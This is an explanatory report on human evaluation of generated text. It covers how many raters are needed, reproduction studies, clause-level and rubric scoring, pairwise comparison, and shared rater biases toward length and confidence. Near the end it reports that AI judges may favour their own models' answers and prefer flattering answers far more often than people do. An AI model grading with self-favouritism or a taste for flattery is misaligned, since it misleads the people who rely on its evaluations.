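| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning, first repeat | 4 | 120 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether paraphrases kept the meaning, second repeat | 4 | 120 | 6 of 6 |
| Overall quality of summaries, first repeat | 2 | 4 | 1 of 1 |
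| Overall quality of summaries, second repeat | 2 | 4 | 0 of 1 |
| Whether rewritten sentences kept the meaning | 6 | 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Factual errors in scientific definitions | 3 | 2 | 1 of 3 |

The whole ranking held in five of the eight repeats. It could hold even when the scores changed. The new raters of children's questions scored every system 0.6 to 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale, but put the three systems in the same order. In one of the paraphrase repeats, Arvan and Parde (2025) found only moderate agreement between individual raters, yet their ranking of the four systems matched the original.

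Some of the failures involved systems that were nearly equal. The two summarisers had average ranks of 1.38 and 1.57 in the original study, and 1.49 and 1.46 in the repeat, which reversed their order. Five of the six sentence rewriters had originally scored between 85 and 90 out of 100, so some changes of order were likely. But the rewriter that originally came first fell from 90 to 46 and finished last, so chance differences between close systems don't explain everything.

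The study of scientific definitions, which had 300 definitions per system but only two raters, shows the danger of using so few raters. In the original study, both raters found an error in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' definitions, respectively. When a new pair repeated the task, the figures were 57%, 51% and 54%. Belz and colleagues gave the task to AI models as a check, and the models ranked the systems in the same order as the original raters had, so the new pair may have been unusual, and adding more definitions would not have corrected for that.

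In the project's results from 2023 to 2025, studies with more raters generally had more repeatable scores. Of the 14 criteria that at least seven people judged, 13 had good or moderate repeatability. The number of raters may not be the cause, since many of the larger studies also asked simpler questions, such as which of two texts was better. One study with three raters had some of the most repeatable scores, while one with more than 130 raters had some of the least repeatable.

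Two other repeat studies had opposite results. In *ReproHum #0087-01*, Loakman and Lin (2024) collected new rankings of three explanations for each of 40 fact-checks and supported the original study's main conclusions. In *ReproHum #0927-03*, Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser could not reproduce the results of a fluency study. Their participants were more inclined to pick a winner than the original participants, and the team had no access to the original pool of raters.

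Published evaluations in general may be less repeatable than these examples. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) looked for evaluations to repeat and found that only 13% of papers had low enough barriers to reproduction. Researchers who keep good records and answer questions about their methods may also run more careful studies.

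## Does a better-designed task reduce the number of raters needed?

The number of raters needed depends on how well individual raters agree, and changing the task can sometimes improve their agreement. By the Spearman–Brown formula, raising single-rater reliability from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the number of raters needed for a panel reliability of 0.80 from 16 to 6.

Cutting the number of raters from 16 to six requires a large improvement in the task. At a reliability of 0.2, differences in raters' severity and taste, together with noise, make up 80% of the variance in ratings. If the differences between texts stay the same, the redesign has to remove more than 60% of that unwanted variance. If the new task takes each rater more than 2.7 times as long, six raters will cost more than 16 did.

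### Judging smaller pieces

A rater who gives a whole summary one score for accuracy has to find the errors, remember them and decide how many points to deduct for each. If raters instead mark each clause as right or wrong, the score can be calculated with a formula. A rater's mistakes on different clauses also partly cancel out. With 23 clauses and a 10% chance of misjudging each, a rater's total will typically be off by only about 6 points out of 100.

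*LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 120 summaries of about 200 words each. Three raters scored each whole summary for faithfulness, meaning the source supports everything in it. Three raters also judged every clause, and the summary's score was the share of clauses they accepted. The table shows the average standard deviation between raters for each method on a 100-point scale. The last column squares the ratio of the two standard deviations to compare how many raters each method needs for the same precision, since averaging k raters divides the variance by k.

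| Summaries of | Whole summary | Clause by clause | Whole-summary raters needed to match one clause-level rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science fiction stories | 18.5 | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| Biomedical articles, with less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 | 1.6 |

The last column assumes that the summaries' true scores are equally spread out under both methods. If clause-level scores all fell between 80 and 90, raters would give similar scores without being any better at telling summaries apart. Some of the gain is probably real, because correlations between human and automatic scores were also more precise with clause-level judgements, and correlations don't depend on the width of the scale. The figure of 7.4 is the least reliable, since the whole-summary scores for stories came from an earlier project with different raters.

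Judging each clause separately does not necessarily take much longer. In a related test, raters took a median of 41 seconds per clause, or about 16 minutes for 23 clauses. Reading the 5,200-word story takes about 20 minutes under either method.

Krishna and colleagues also simulated raters who each judged only a random half of the clauses to save time. Their scores ranked summaries much as the full scores did (a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89), but the standard deviation between raters rose by 30% to 40%. Two such raters are together about as precise as one who judges everything, and both still have to read the source. Highlighting the relevant source passages did not improve agreement on whether a clause contained an error, which was 0.71 (Fleiss' kappa) without highlights and 0.63 to 0.64 with them.

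Clause-level scores don't reflect the importance of an error, because getting a date wrong counts as much as naming the wrong murderer. They also can't measure qualities of the text as a whole. *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) had physicians judge long answers to 300 patients' questions. Judging sentence by sentence improved agreement on correctness, while judging whole answers improved agreement on relevance. Agreement on whether an answer communicated risks was inconsistent.

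Even factual judgements about single statements can be difficult. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), pairs of annotators judged whether 972 statements from AI-written medical answers were factual, and their agreement (alpha) was only 0.51. Agreement was 0.74 on whether an answer covered a given point, a task closer to a simple search.

### Checklists of criteria

A *rubric* here is a list of requirements that a rater marks as met or not met. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of professional tasks, uses rubrics that average 71 criteria, such as whether a calculated value falls within a stated tolerance. Three experts independently checked one piece of AI-produced work for each of 50 tasks. Any two experts gave the same verdict on 99.8% of criteria, compared with about 58% expected by chance.

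Raters in Singh and colleagues' test agreed almost unanimously, so a second rater adds almost nothing. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked experts which of two pieces of professional work was better overall, agreement was only 70.8%. However, Singh and colleagues tested only the more heavily weighted criteria, to focus on factual, quantitative and structural requirements. They say that objective checks should produce near-unanimous agreement.

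A rubric's author decides some of the questions that raters would otherwise disagree about, such as how much clarity matters relative to accuracy. Suppose report A passes three factual checks and fails two clarity checks, while report B does the opposite. If every check counts equally, A wins by 60% to 40%. If the author gives the clarity checks double weight, B wins by 57% to 43%. Raters can agree on all five checks under either weighting, so their agreement is not evidence that the right report won.

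Each expert in the MKA test saw only one piece of work per task, so the test could not show whether rubric scores would produce the same winner as an overall comparison. A team can check this by having some raters compare whole texts without the rubric. It can also ask two experts to write rubrics separately and see whether both produce the same ranking.

Rubrics also take a long time to write. Each MKA task took an expert 3 to 8 hours, including the input files and a model solution. That time can be worthwhile when many systems attempt the same task, but an editor with 100 different stories would need criteria general enough to fit all of them. Raters may easily agree on whether "the ending resolves the main conflict", but that doesn't reliably show whether the story is good.

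### Comparing texts instead of scoring them

In *comparative judgement*, raters see two texts at a time and choose the better one, and a statistical model turns their choices into a score for each text. Raters don't have to decide what a 4 out of 5 means, so it doesn't matter if some are harsher than others.

The usual model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives each text a score *s*. The probability that text A beats text B depends only on the difference between their scores:

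P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If two texts have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A text that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance. Software finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. The model can also rank texts that nobody compared directly. If A is 1 point above B and B is 1 point above C, A should beat C 88% of the time.

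In *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets*, Henkel and Hills (2023) had some online workers decide whether short answers to reading questions were correct, and others choose the more correct of two answers. Alpha rose from 0.66 for single answers to 0.80 for comparisons, and accuracy rose from 73% to 86%. For recordings of students reading aloud, alpha rose from 0.70 to 0.78.

Much of the gain in accuracy probably came from pairing a correct answer with an incorrect one. If impressions of an answer's correctness follow a bell curve, someone who judges about 73% of single answers correctly should pick the correct answer from such a pair about 81% of the time, without reading any more carefully. Raters comparing two essays of similar quality would not have this advantage. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found higher agreement for comparisons,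 but captions are again much shorter than essays.

Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error*, used simulations to separate the possible reasons why pairwise comparison might have an advantage. Simulated raters sorted 512 items into those above and below average. In one method, three raters voted on each item. In the other, raters compared random pairs of items, and the Elo rating system from chess turned the results into scores.

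Comparisons were more accurate than majority voting when raters had different thresholds for saying yes. When raters perceived the same item differently, the two methods were equally accurate for the same number of judgements. We would expect this if comparisons remove differences in severity but not in taste. A bias that most raters shared also remained, although it affected fewer labels than under majority voting.

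The simulations counted one comparison as equal to one vote. This is reasonable for tweets, but comparing two research reports can take twice as long as judging one, which could cancel the advantage of comparisons.

### How many comparisons does each text need?

*A meta analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) analyses 49 assessments, mostly of students' work. Each piece of work had to appear in 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and in 26 to 37 for 0.90. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) examines 101 datasets and recommends collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are texts. Thirty essays would need 300 comparisons, and each essay would appear in 20 of them, because every comparison involves two essays.

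Judging a text in 20 comparisons does not obviously take less time than scoring it 16 times, the number of scores needed for a reliability of 0.80 when single-rater reliability is 0.2. Comparative judgement saves reading time only if raters can remember texts from earlier comparisons or choose between texts quickly. That is realistic for a page of schoolwork but much less so for a 40-page report.

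The recommendation may also be too low for texts of similar quality. Kinnear and colleagues report that scores in this kind of study usually have a standard deviation of 1.5 to 3.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard deviation of 1.5 means two raters agree on about 71% of randomly chosen pairs. If they agree on only 60%, as readers of long texts often do, I estimate that each text needs about 35 appearances for a reliability of 0.80.

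These reliabilities come from a measure called *scale separation reliability*:

(variance of scores − average squared standard error) / variance of scores

This measure can make a small panel look more dependable than it is, because the standard errors shrink as comparisons accumulate, even if the same few people make them all. In one study with nine novice raters, the measure was 0.76. But when Kinnear and colleagues repeatedly split the nine into two groups and calculated the items' scores separately for each group, the two sets of scores typically correlated at only 0.26. Halving the data explains only part of that gap. In *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*, Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma also warn that the measure can be too high when raters apply different standards, or when software chooses each pair based on earlier results.

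More comparisons do not make people's tastes more alike. Three of the studies that Kinnear and colleagues examined, on coffee, ice cream and pizza, had reliabilities below 0.80 even with more than 100 comparisons per item. Comparative judgement also gives no absolute standard, so a team that needs one can include a few texts whose quality it has already established.

### Training and clearer guidelines

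Trainers typically show raters example texts with agreed scores, then have them score some texts and discuss where their scores differ. This can teach raters to interpret the criteria the same way and to score with similar severity.

Of the two effects, the one on severity is better documented. *Re-training writing raters online* compared online and face-to-face retraining for people who marked students' writing. Both forms brought the raters closer together in severity. The raters were already consistent before the training, and their consistency changed little.

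Removing differences in rater severity alone would usually reduce the panel by only a few raters. Suppose single-rater reliability is 0.2 and severity accounts for 15% of the variance. If training removed all of that variance, reliability would rise to 0.2/0.85, or 0.24, and the panel would need 13 raters instead of 16 to reach a reliability of 0.80. A team that only needs a ranking can get the same benefit without training by having every rater score every text.

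Fixing the instructions can have a larger effect. By the Spearman–Brown formula, dropping the faulty criterion from Marcoci and colleagues' scoring guide would cut the number of raters needed for a reliability of 0.80 from seven or eight to about four. *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* describes a similar result from Harsch and Martin (2012), who found that agreement rose when novice raters used a scale revised in response to their comments. Asking a few raters to explain their scores in a pilot is a sensible first step because it can reveal a faulty criterion before the team pays for a large panel.

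Training raters is less suitable when the aim is to find out what ordinary readers think. Readers who have learned to reward a clear thesis and penalise long sentences may agree more, but they no longer represent the public. They may also pick up their trainer's mistakes, so a fair test of repeatability would use a second panel with a different trainer.

### Selecting raters who agree

A team can also keep the same task and choose its raters more carefully. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) started with 200 experienced workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site. The workers judged three summaries on six qualities, such as coherence and faithfulness. They qualified if they passed an attention check and made at most one mistake by the researchers' own standard. Only 26 did, and 12 of them finished a longer test of ten tasks. Finding each of the 12 cost about $43.

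Eight of the 12 then completed a new task, rating how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Their alpha was 0.534, compared with 0.080 for 276 workers who had not gone through the selection. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a panel would need 4 selected workers or 46 unselected ones to reach a reliability of 0.80.

This is a very large saving, but part of it comes from removing workers who weren't trying. Of the original 200 workers, 62 failed the attention check, and the unselected group probably included many like them. A team that already has conscientious readers should expect a smaller saving.

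The selected workers were not clearly more correct. On 50 questions that experts also judged, the correlation between the selected workers' scores and the experts' was 0.03. The 95% interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their procedure does not guarantee correctness.

Selecting raters because they agree with each other is even riskier, since it can favour a shared habit. Suppose 30 out of 100 candidates always choose the longer of two texts, while the other 70 judge quality and agree with each other 60% of the time. If length is unrelated to quality, a candidate from one group agrees with a candidate from the other half the time. On average, someone who chooses by length will agree with 65% of the other candidates' choices, and someone who judges quality will agree with only 57%. A team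 that kept the 20 candidates with the highest agreement would hire only people who choose by length. Because they would agree on every pair of texts, a single rater would appear to be enough.

Statistical filters that remove inconsistent raters after the work is done carry the same risk. Zhang and colleagues applied one to the unselected workers. The strictest setting raised alpha from 0.08 to 0.75, but it kept only 7.6% of the workers and left 12 of the 30 tasks with no ratings. Alpha is hard to interpret after this kind of filtering because the filter favours raters whose answers agree.

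It is safer to select raters using test items with a known answer, such as a pair in which one text contains a planted contradiction, and to include pairs in which the better text is shorter or plainer. The team can then have a small unselected group judge some of the same real texts as the selected raters. If the two groups prefer different texts, the selection has changed whose opinion the panel represents, and the smaller panel can't replace a larger unselected one.

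## When is a stable majority still misleading?

Averaging over more raters cancels errors that differ from rater to rater, but it doesn't remove an error that most raters make in the same direction, because most new raters will make it too.

Suppose report A deserves 7 out of 10 and report B deserves 6. B is longer, and readers give it an average of 1.5 extra points for its length. Each score also contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 2 points.

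| Readers on the panel | Chance that the panel picks the better report |
|---|---|
| 1 | 43% |
| 25 | 19% |
| 100 | 4% |

A single reader sometimes picks the better report because independent errors happen to outweigh the bias. In a panel of 100, those errors mostly cancel out, so the majority almost never picks the better report. Two such panels would agree with each other 93% of the time, nearly always on the worse report.

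Like an error shared within one panel, a bias shared by the whole pool can improve the agreement figures. Suppose the true quality of a set of reports has a variance of 1, and the raters' independent errors have a variance of 3. Single-rater reliability is 1/4, or 0.25, and the average of 25 raters' scores correlates at 0.94 with true quality. Now suppose all the raters also reward length, which is unrelated to quality and adds 1 to the variance of their scores. Reliability rises to 2/5, or 0.40, but the average's correlation with true quality falls to 0.69. In the four-part model of a rating, the shared liking for length counts as item quality.

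### Length, confidence and polish

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how much length matters to experts. They had an AI model produce legal work for 30 tasks at three levels of quality, by asking for more or less depth, precision and completeness. When 51 lawyers compared the versions, they chose the better one 66.9% of the time. Their pooled choices ranked the three levels almost exactly as intended, with an average rank correlation of 0.91. But the better version was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons.

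The researchers then reversed the difference in length. They kept each "excellent" version and had the AI write a new weaker version that was longer. Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge 300 of these pairs. They had chosen the excellent version 70.3% of the time in the original pairs, but only 43.7% of the time in the new ones.

If length helped the excellent version in the first round as much as it hurt it in the second, half of this drop, about 13 points, is the effect of length. That leaves 7 of the 20 points by which the excellent version beat an even split in the first round. The estimate is rough, since the 95% interval for the drop runs from 11 to 41 points. The lawyers may also have been right to prefer the longer versions, which could have contained more useful analysis, but they typically spent only about two minutes on a comparison, which is little time to check legal reasoning.

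A confident tone can also mislead raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had AI models write answers in an assertive or a cautious tone, asked crowdworkers to mark the factual errors, and carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They also judged that the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written with no instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims. Adding more crowdworkers would only have made the wrong ranking look more certain.

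Asking about each quality separately does not fully solve this problem. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. The crowdworkers rightly called it irrelevant, but they also rated it as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the question. A bad first impression had apparently lowered their factuality ratings.

Presentation influences expert raters too. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,804 choices that more than 700 clinicians made between AI answers. The clinicians also rated the answers for accuracy and harmlessness. Length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of their choices than accuracy and harmlessness did. This comparison somewhat overstates the influence of presentation, because completeness is also a matter of medical substance, and an incomplete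 answer may omit a warning sign. Still, the model that clinicians most often preferred received failing marks for harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, compared with 6.8% for one of the least preferred. The models answered different mixes of questions, so these rates are only roughly comparable.

### When events show who was right

It is usually hard to check whether a panel rewarded the right things, but forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Forecasters estimated the probability of an event and often explained their reasoning. In the last season, other forecasters rated the usefulness of these explanations from 1 to 5, without seeing the probabilities. The raters had forecast the same questions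 themselves and had a checklist of good forecasting habits.

Individual raters agreed only modestly, with an average kappa of 0.24, but the 5,190 explanations received 58,104 ratings, or about 11 each. The average of 11 such ratings has a reliability of roughly 0.8 by the Spearman–Brown formula.

The average rating was fairly stable, with a reliability of 0.8, but its correlation with forecast accuracy was only 0.07. More raters would hardly have helped, because even a perfectly reliable average would raise the correlation only to about 0.07/√0.8, or 0.08.

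Luck accounts for part of the low correlation, since a well-reasoned forecast can turn out badly. But the raters also missed information in the explanations. An automated score based on patterns of reasoning correlated at 0.23 with the accuracy of the same forecasts.

The raters noticed many of the right features but gave them the wrong weights. They tended to reward concrete facts, which predicted accuracy, and penalise gut feeling, which predicted inaccuracy. They also rewarded length (measured as the square root of the word count), which had a correlation of 0.62 with their ratings but −0.03 with accuracy. Extreme confidence was the strongest predictor of an inaccurate forecast once other features were taken into account, but it had almost no effect on the ratings.

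Human ratings were more useful for judging forecasters than for judging single forecasts. Among 141 forecasters with at least ten rated explanations, average ratings had a correlation of 0.40 with accuracy. The correlation for the automated score was 0.50, but the difference could be due to chance.

In a second study, with different forecasters and questions, raters said how much an explanation helped them update their own forecasts. Their average ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.19, slightly better than the automated score's 0.16. Large panels therefore do not always reward the wrong features, and the more practical question may have helped. Nobody could have told from the agreement between raters which of the two panels was the better guide to accuracy.

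### Groups that a majority hides

A majority verdict can describe the pool correctly and still be wrong for many of the people in it. Suppose 70% of readers prefer plain prose and 30% prefer ornate prose, and each reader picks the story in their preferred style 90% of the time. The plain story receives 66% of all votes (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), and the majority of a 25-reader panel chooses it about 95% of the time. That verdict is stable, but nine out of ten readers in the smaller group would choose the other story.

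A panel drawn from a pool with the opposite proportions would choose the ornate story just as reliably. In the same way, most of the trained writers rejected the prompted AI excerpts, while most of the general readers preferred them.

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) measured how well majority labels agreed with each annotator's own labels. In one dataset, 82 annotators labelled the emotions in 58,011 texts. For disgust, kappa between the majority label and an annotator's own labels was below 0.3 for 27 of the 82. In another dataset, on whether texts were positive, kappa was also below 0.3 for about a third of the 1,481 annotators.

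These figures do not prove that a third of annotators held a distinct point of view. Some may have been careless, and kappa can be low for a label that few texts receive. The emotion data also averaged fewer than four labels per text, so many majorities would have changed with another set of annotators. On the other hand, each annotator's own vote counted towards the majority, which makes their agreement with it look higher than it was.

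The annotators' backgrounds explained little of the variation. In the second dataset, average agreement with the majority was 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators. This gap was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. Differences by gender and politics were not significant. A panel with a representative racial mix would therefore be fairer, but its majority would still represent many individuals poorly.

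### Keeping every label and choosing one

Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend that researchers publish each annotator's labels, preferably anonymously, and, where they can do so responsibly, information about the annotators' backgrounds. A count alone for each text, such as 66 votes to 34, would show how divided opinion was but not whether the same people were in the minority every time, which is the sign of a hidden group.

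Individual labels also let researchers find groups without knowing anyone's background. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, measured agreement between pairs of annotators in 40 datasets and grouped those who tended to agree. Software trained on the groups' separate labels classified texts better than software trained on majority labels. However, the researchers scored both against the majority label, so the method designed to preserve different perspectives still had to produce one answer.

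Many practical decisions also require a single answer, so a distribution of opinions is not enough. A moderator has to remove a comment or leave it up, and an editor has to accept a story or reject it.

The distribution of ratings lets users of a dataset choose a suitable rule for the verdict, and the majority is only one option. In some of the hate speech datasets that Belay and colleagues used, a 2 to 2 tie between "hate" and another label counted as "hate". Website moderators who worry more about missing hate speech than about removing harmless comments could go further and act whenever at least 30% of raters object. A magazine editor might prefer a story that a third of readers love to one that everybody finds acceptable. It makes sense to keep the distribution because neither the moderators nor the editor can apply their rule to a dataset that contains only majority labels.

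Some research questions don't need a single label for every text. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, suggest reporting a range when some texts have more than one defensible label. For example, if 40 out of 100 speeches clearly contain a threat, 45 clearly do not and 15 could be labelled either way, the share with a threat is between 40% and 55%.

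Ratings may also vary widely because the question is vague, rather than because the raters have different values. In one task that Nakamura and colleagues studied, clearer instructions raised alpha among three coders from about 0.27 to 0.64. Much of the original disagreement was apparently about what the instructions meant, so preserving it as diversity of opinion would be a mistake.

### Why human agreement is not a ceiling for automated judges

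Researchers who use AI to judge texts often compare the rate at which the AI agrees with a person to the rate at which two people agree with each other. A good judge can agree with people more often than they agree among themselves, so the second rate is not an upper limit on the first.

When 70% of readers prefer story A, two randomly chosen readers agree only 58% of the time, because either may be in the minority. A judge that always picks the story most readers prefer agrees with a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time.

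| Pool's support for its favourite | Two readers agree | Perfect predictor of the majority agrees with one reader |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 60% |
| 70% | 58% | 70% |
| 90% | 82% | 90% |
| Varied, with an alpha of 0.2 | 60% | 69% |

The last row uses the same Beta(2,2) model as the earlier majority-vote calculations. In that model, a judge that agrees with individual readers 60% of the time does as well as a single reader, but is still 9 points short of the best possible score.

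Nakamura and colleagues found that some AI models agreed with human raters more than the raters agreed with each other. They had 13 models and three doctoral students label texts from 14 political science studies. In the seven studies where the students agreed least, their average alpha was 0.28, while alpha between the students and each model except the weakest was between 0.29 and 0.44. The researchers argue that human labels should not automatically take precedence over a model's, since the humans often disagreed with each other.

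GDPval's automated grader did less well. Patwardhan and colleagues report that it agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, which they describe as a gap of only 5 points. But if we treat 70.8% as agreement on a balanced two-way choice and use the same family of distributions, a perfect predictor of the majority would agree with one expert about 78% of the time, so the grader was about 13 points below the maximum. Ties and unequal support for the two sides make this estimate approximate.

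The grader may also have a bias that the average does not show. It used OpenAI's GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts about work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that AI models often favour their own answers. Human experts also agree less with each other about strong models' work, so favouritism may not be the whole explanation. If the grader does favour some models, grading more tasks will not remove that error from comparisons between systems.

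### How many humans is a judge worth?

A gap of a few points in agreement is hard to interpret. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, convert it into a number of people. A judge's *rater equivalence* is the size of the smallest human panel that would do the same job at least as well. To calculate it:

1. Set aside one person's label for each item.
2. Draw panels of one, two, three or more people from the remaining raters, and combine each panel's labels.
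3. Measure how well panels of each size predict the labels that were set aside.
4. Score the automated judge against the same labels, and find the panel size with the same score.

A judge can be equivalent to a fractional number of raters. In one example, a judge is equivalent to 1.96 raters, which means it does as well as a panel with two people rating 96% of items and one person rating the rest.

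The table applies the method to simple majority votes in the Beta(2,2) model:

| Panel size | Agreement with one further reader |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 3 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 64.3% |
| 7 | 65.2% |
| 11 | 66.2% |
| 25 | 67.4% |
| Everyone in the pool | 68.8% |

A judge that agrees with individual readers 65% of the time does so only slightly more often than a single reader would, but about as often as the combined judgment of nearly seven readers. Its rater equivalence is therefore nearly seven. GDPval's grader scored lower than a single expert, so its rater equivalence is less than one.

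Because the curve is so flat, a precise estimate requires many items. If a judge scores 65% on 600 pairs, the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 69%, so the judge could be equivalent to fewer than three readers or to as many as the entire pool. A poor method of combining votes also weakens the human panels, making the judge look better than it is.

Resnick and colleagues recommend scoring a judge against one person at a time and averaging the results, instead of scoring it against a majority label. Suppose 60% of people find each comment in a set offensive. A judge that always says "offensive" agrees with 60% of people, but it would agree with the majority of a very large panel on close to 100% of the comments. They recommend this method when opinions can legitimately differ, or when mistakes on clear items are worse than mistakes on close ones.

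Rater equivalence measures how well a judge predicts people's choices, and a judge can do that without assessing quality. In the original comparisons in *JudgmentBench*, a program that always chose the longer document would have agreed with individual lawyers about 67% of the time. The majority choice of the other lawyers agreed with them 66.2% of the time, so by this measure the program would have done as well as a panel of lawyers. The lawyers usually saw different versions of the documents, which probably lowered the panel's figure.

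Automated judges can also score higher by repeating human mistakes. Suppose human labels are correct on 90% of items. A judge that is always correct scores 90% against those labels. A second judge that repeats every human mistake and gets another 10% of items wrong also scores 90%, although it is correct on only 80% of items.

Some AI judges share the human preference for longer answers, perhaps more strongly. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of AI judges in several languages, human annotators strongly preferred longer answers in some cases, choosing them 85.6% of the time when judging relevance in Hindi. When annotators called a tie and an AI judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Two of the smaller models favoured length slightly less than people did. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, includes 419 cases where GPT-4o, a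 2024 model, disagreed with the human choice. In 248 of them, GPT-4o chose a longer answer over the shorter one that people preferred.

AI judges can also have biases that people lack. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that AI judges preferred flattering or overly agreeable answers about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose them about half the time. Comparing a judge with human raters would reveal such a bias, but not one that the judge and the raters share.

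Detecting a shared bias requires evidence other than the raters' opinions. Resnick and colleagues advise using the true answer wherever it is available, even for only part of the data, such as medical scans followed by a biopsy or forecasts of events that have since happened. They also prove that no fixed panel size guarantees the right score when a true answer exists but nobody can obtain it, and mistakes on hard and easy items are equally harmful. A panel of three can rank two judges in the wrong order when a single rater would have ranked them correctly.
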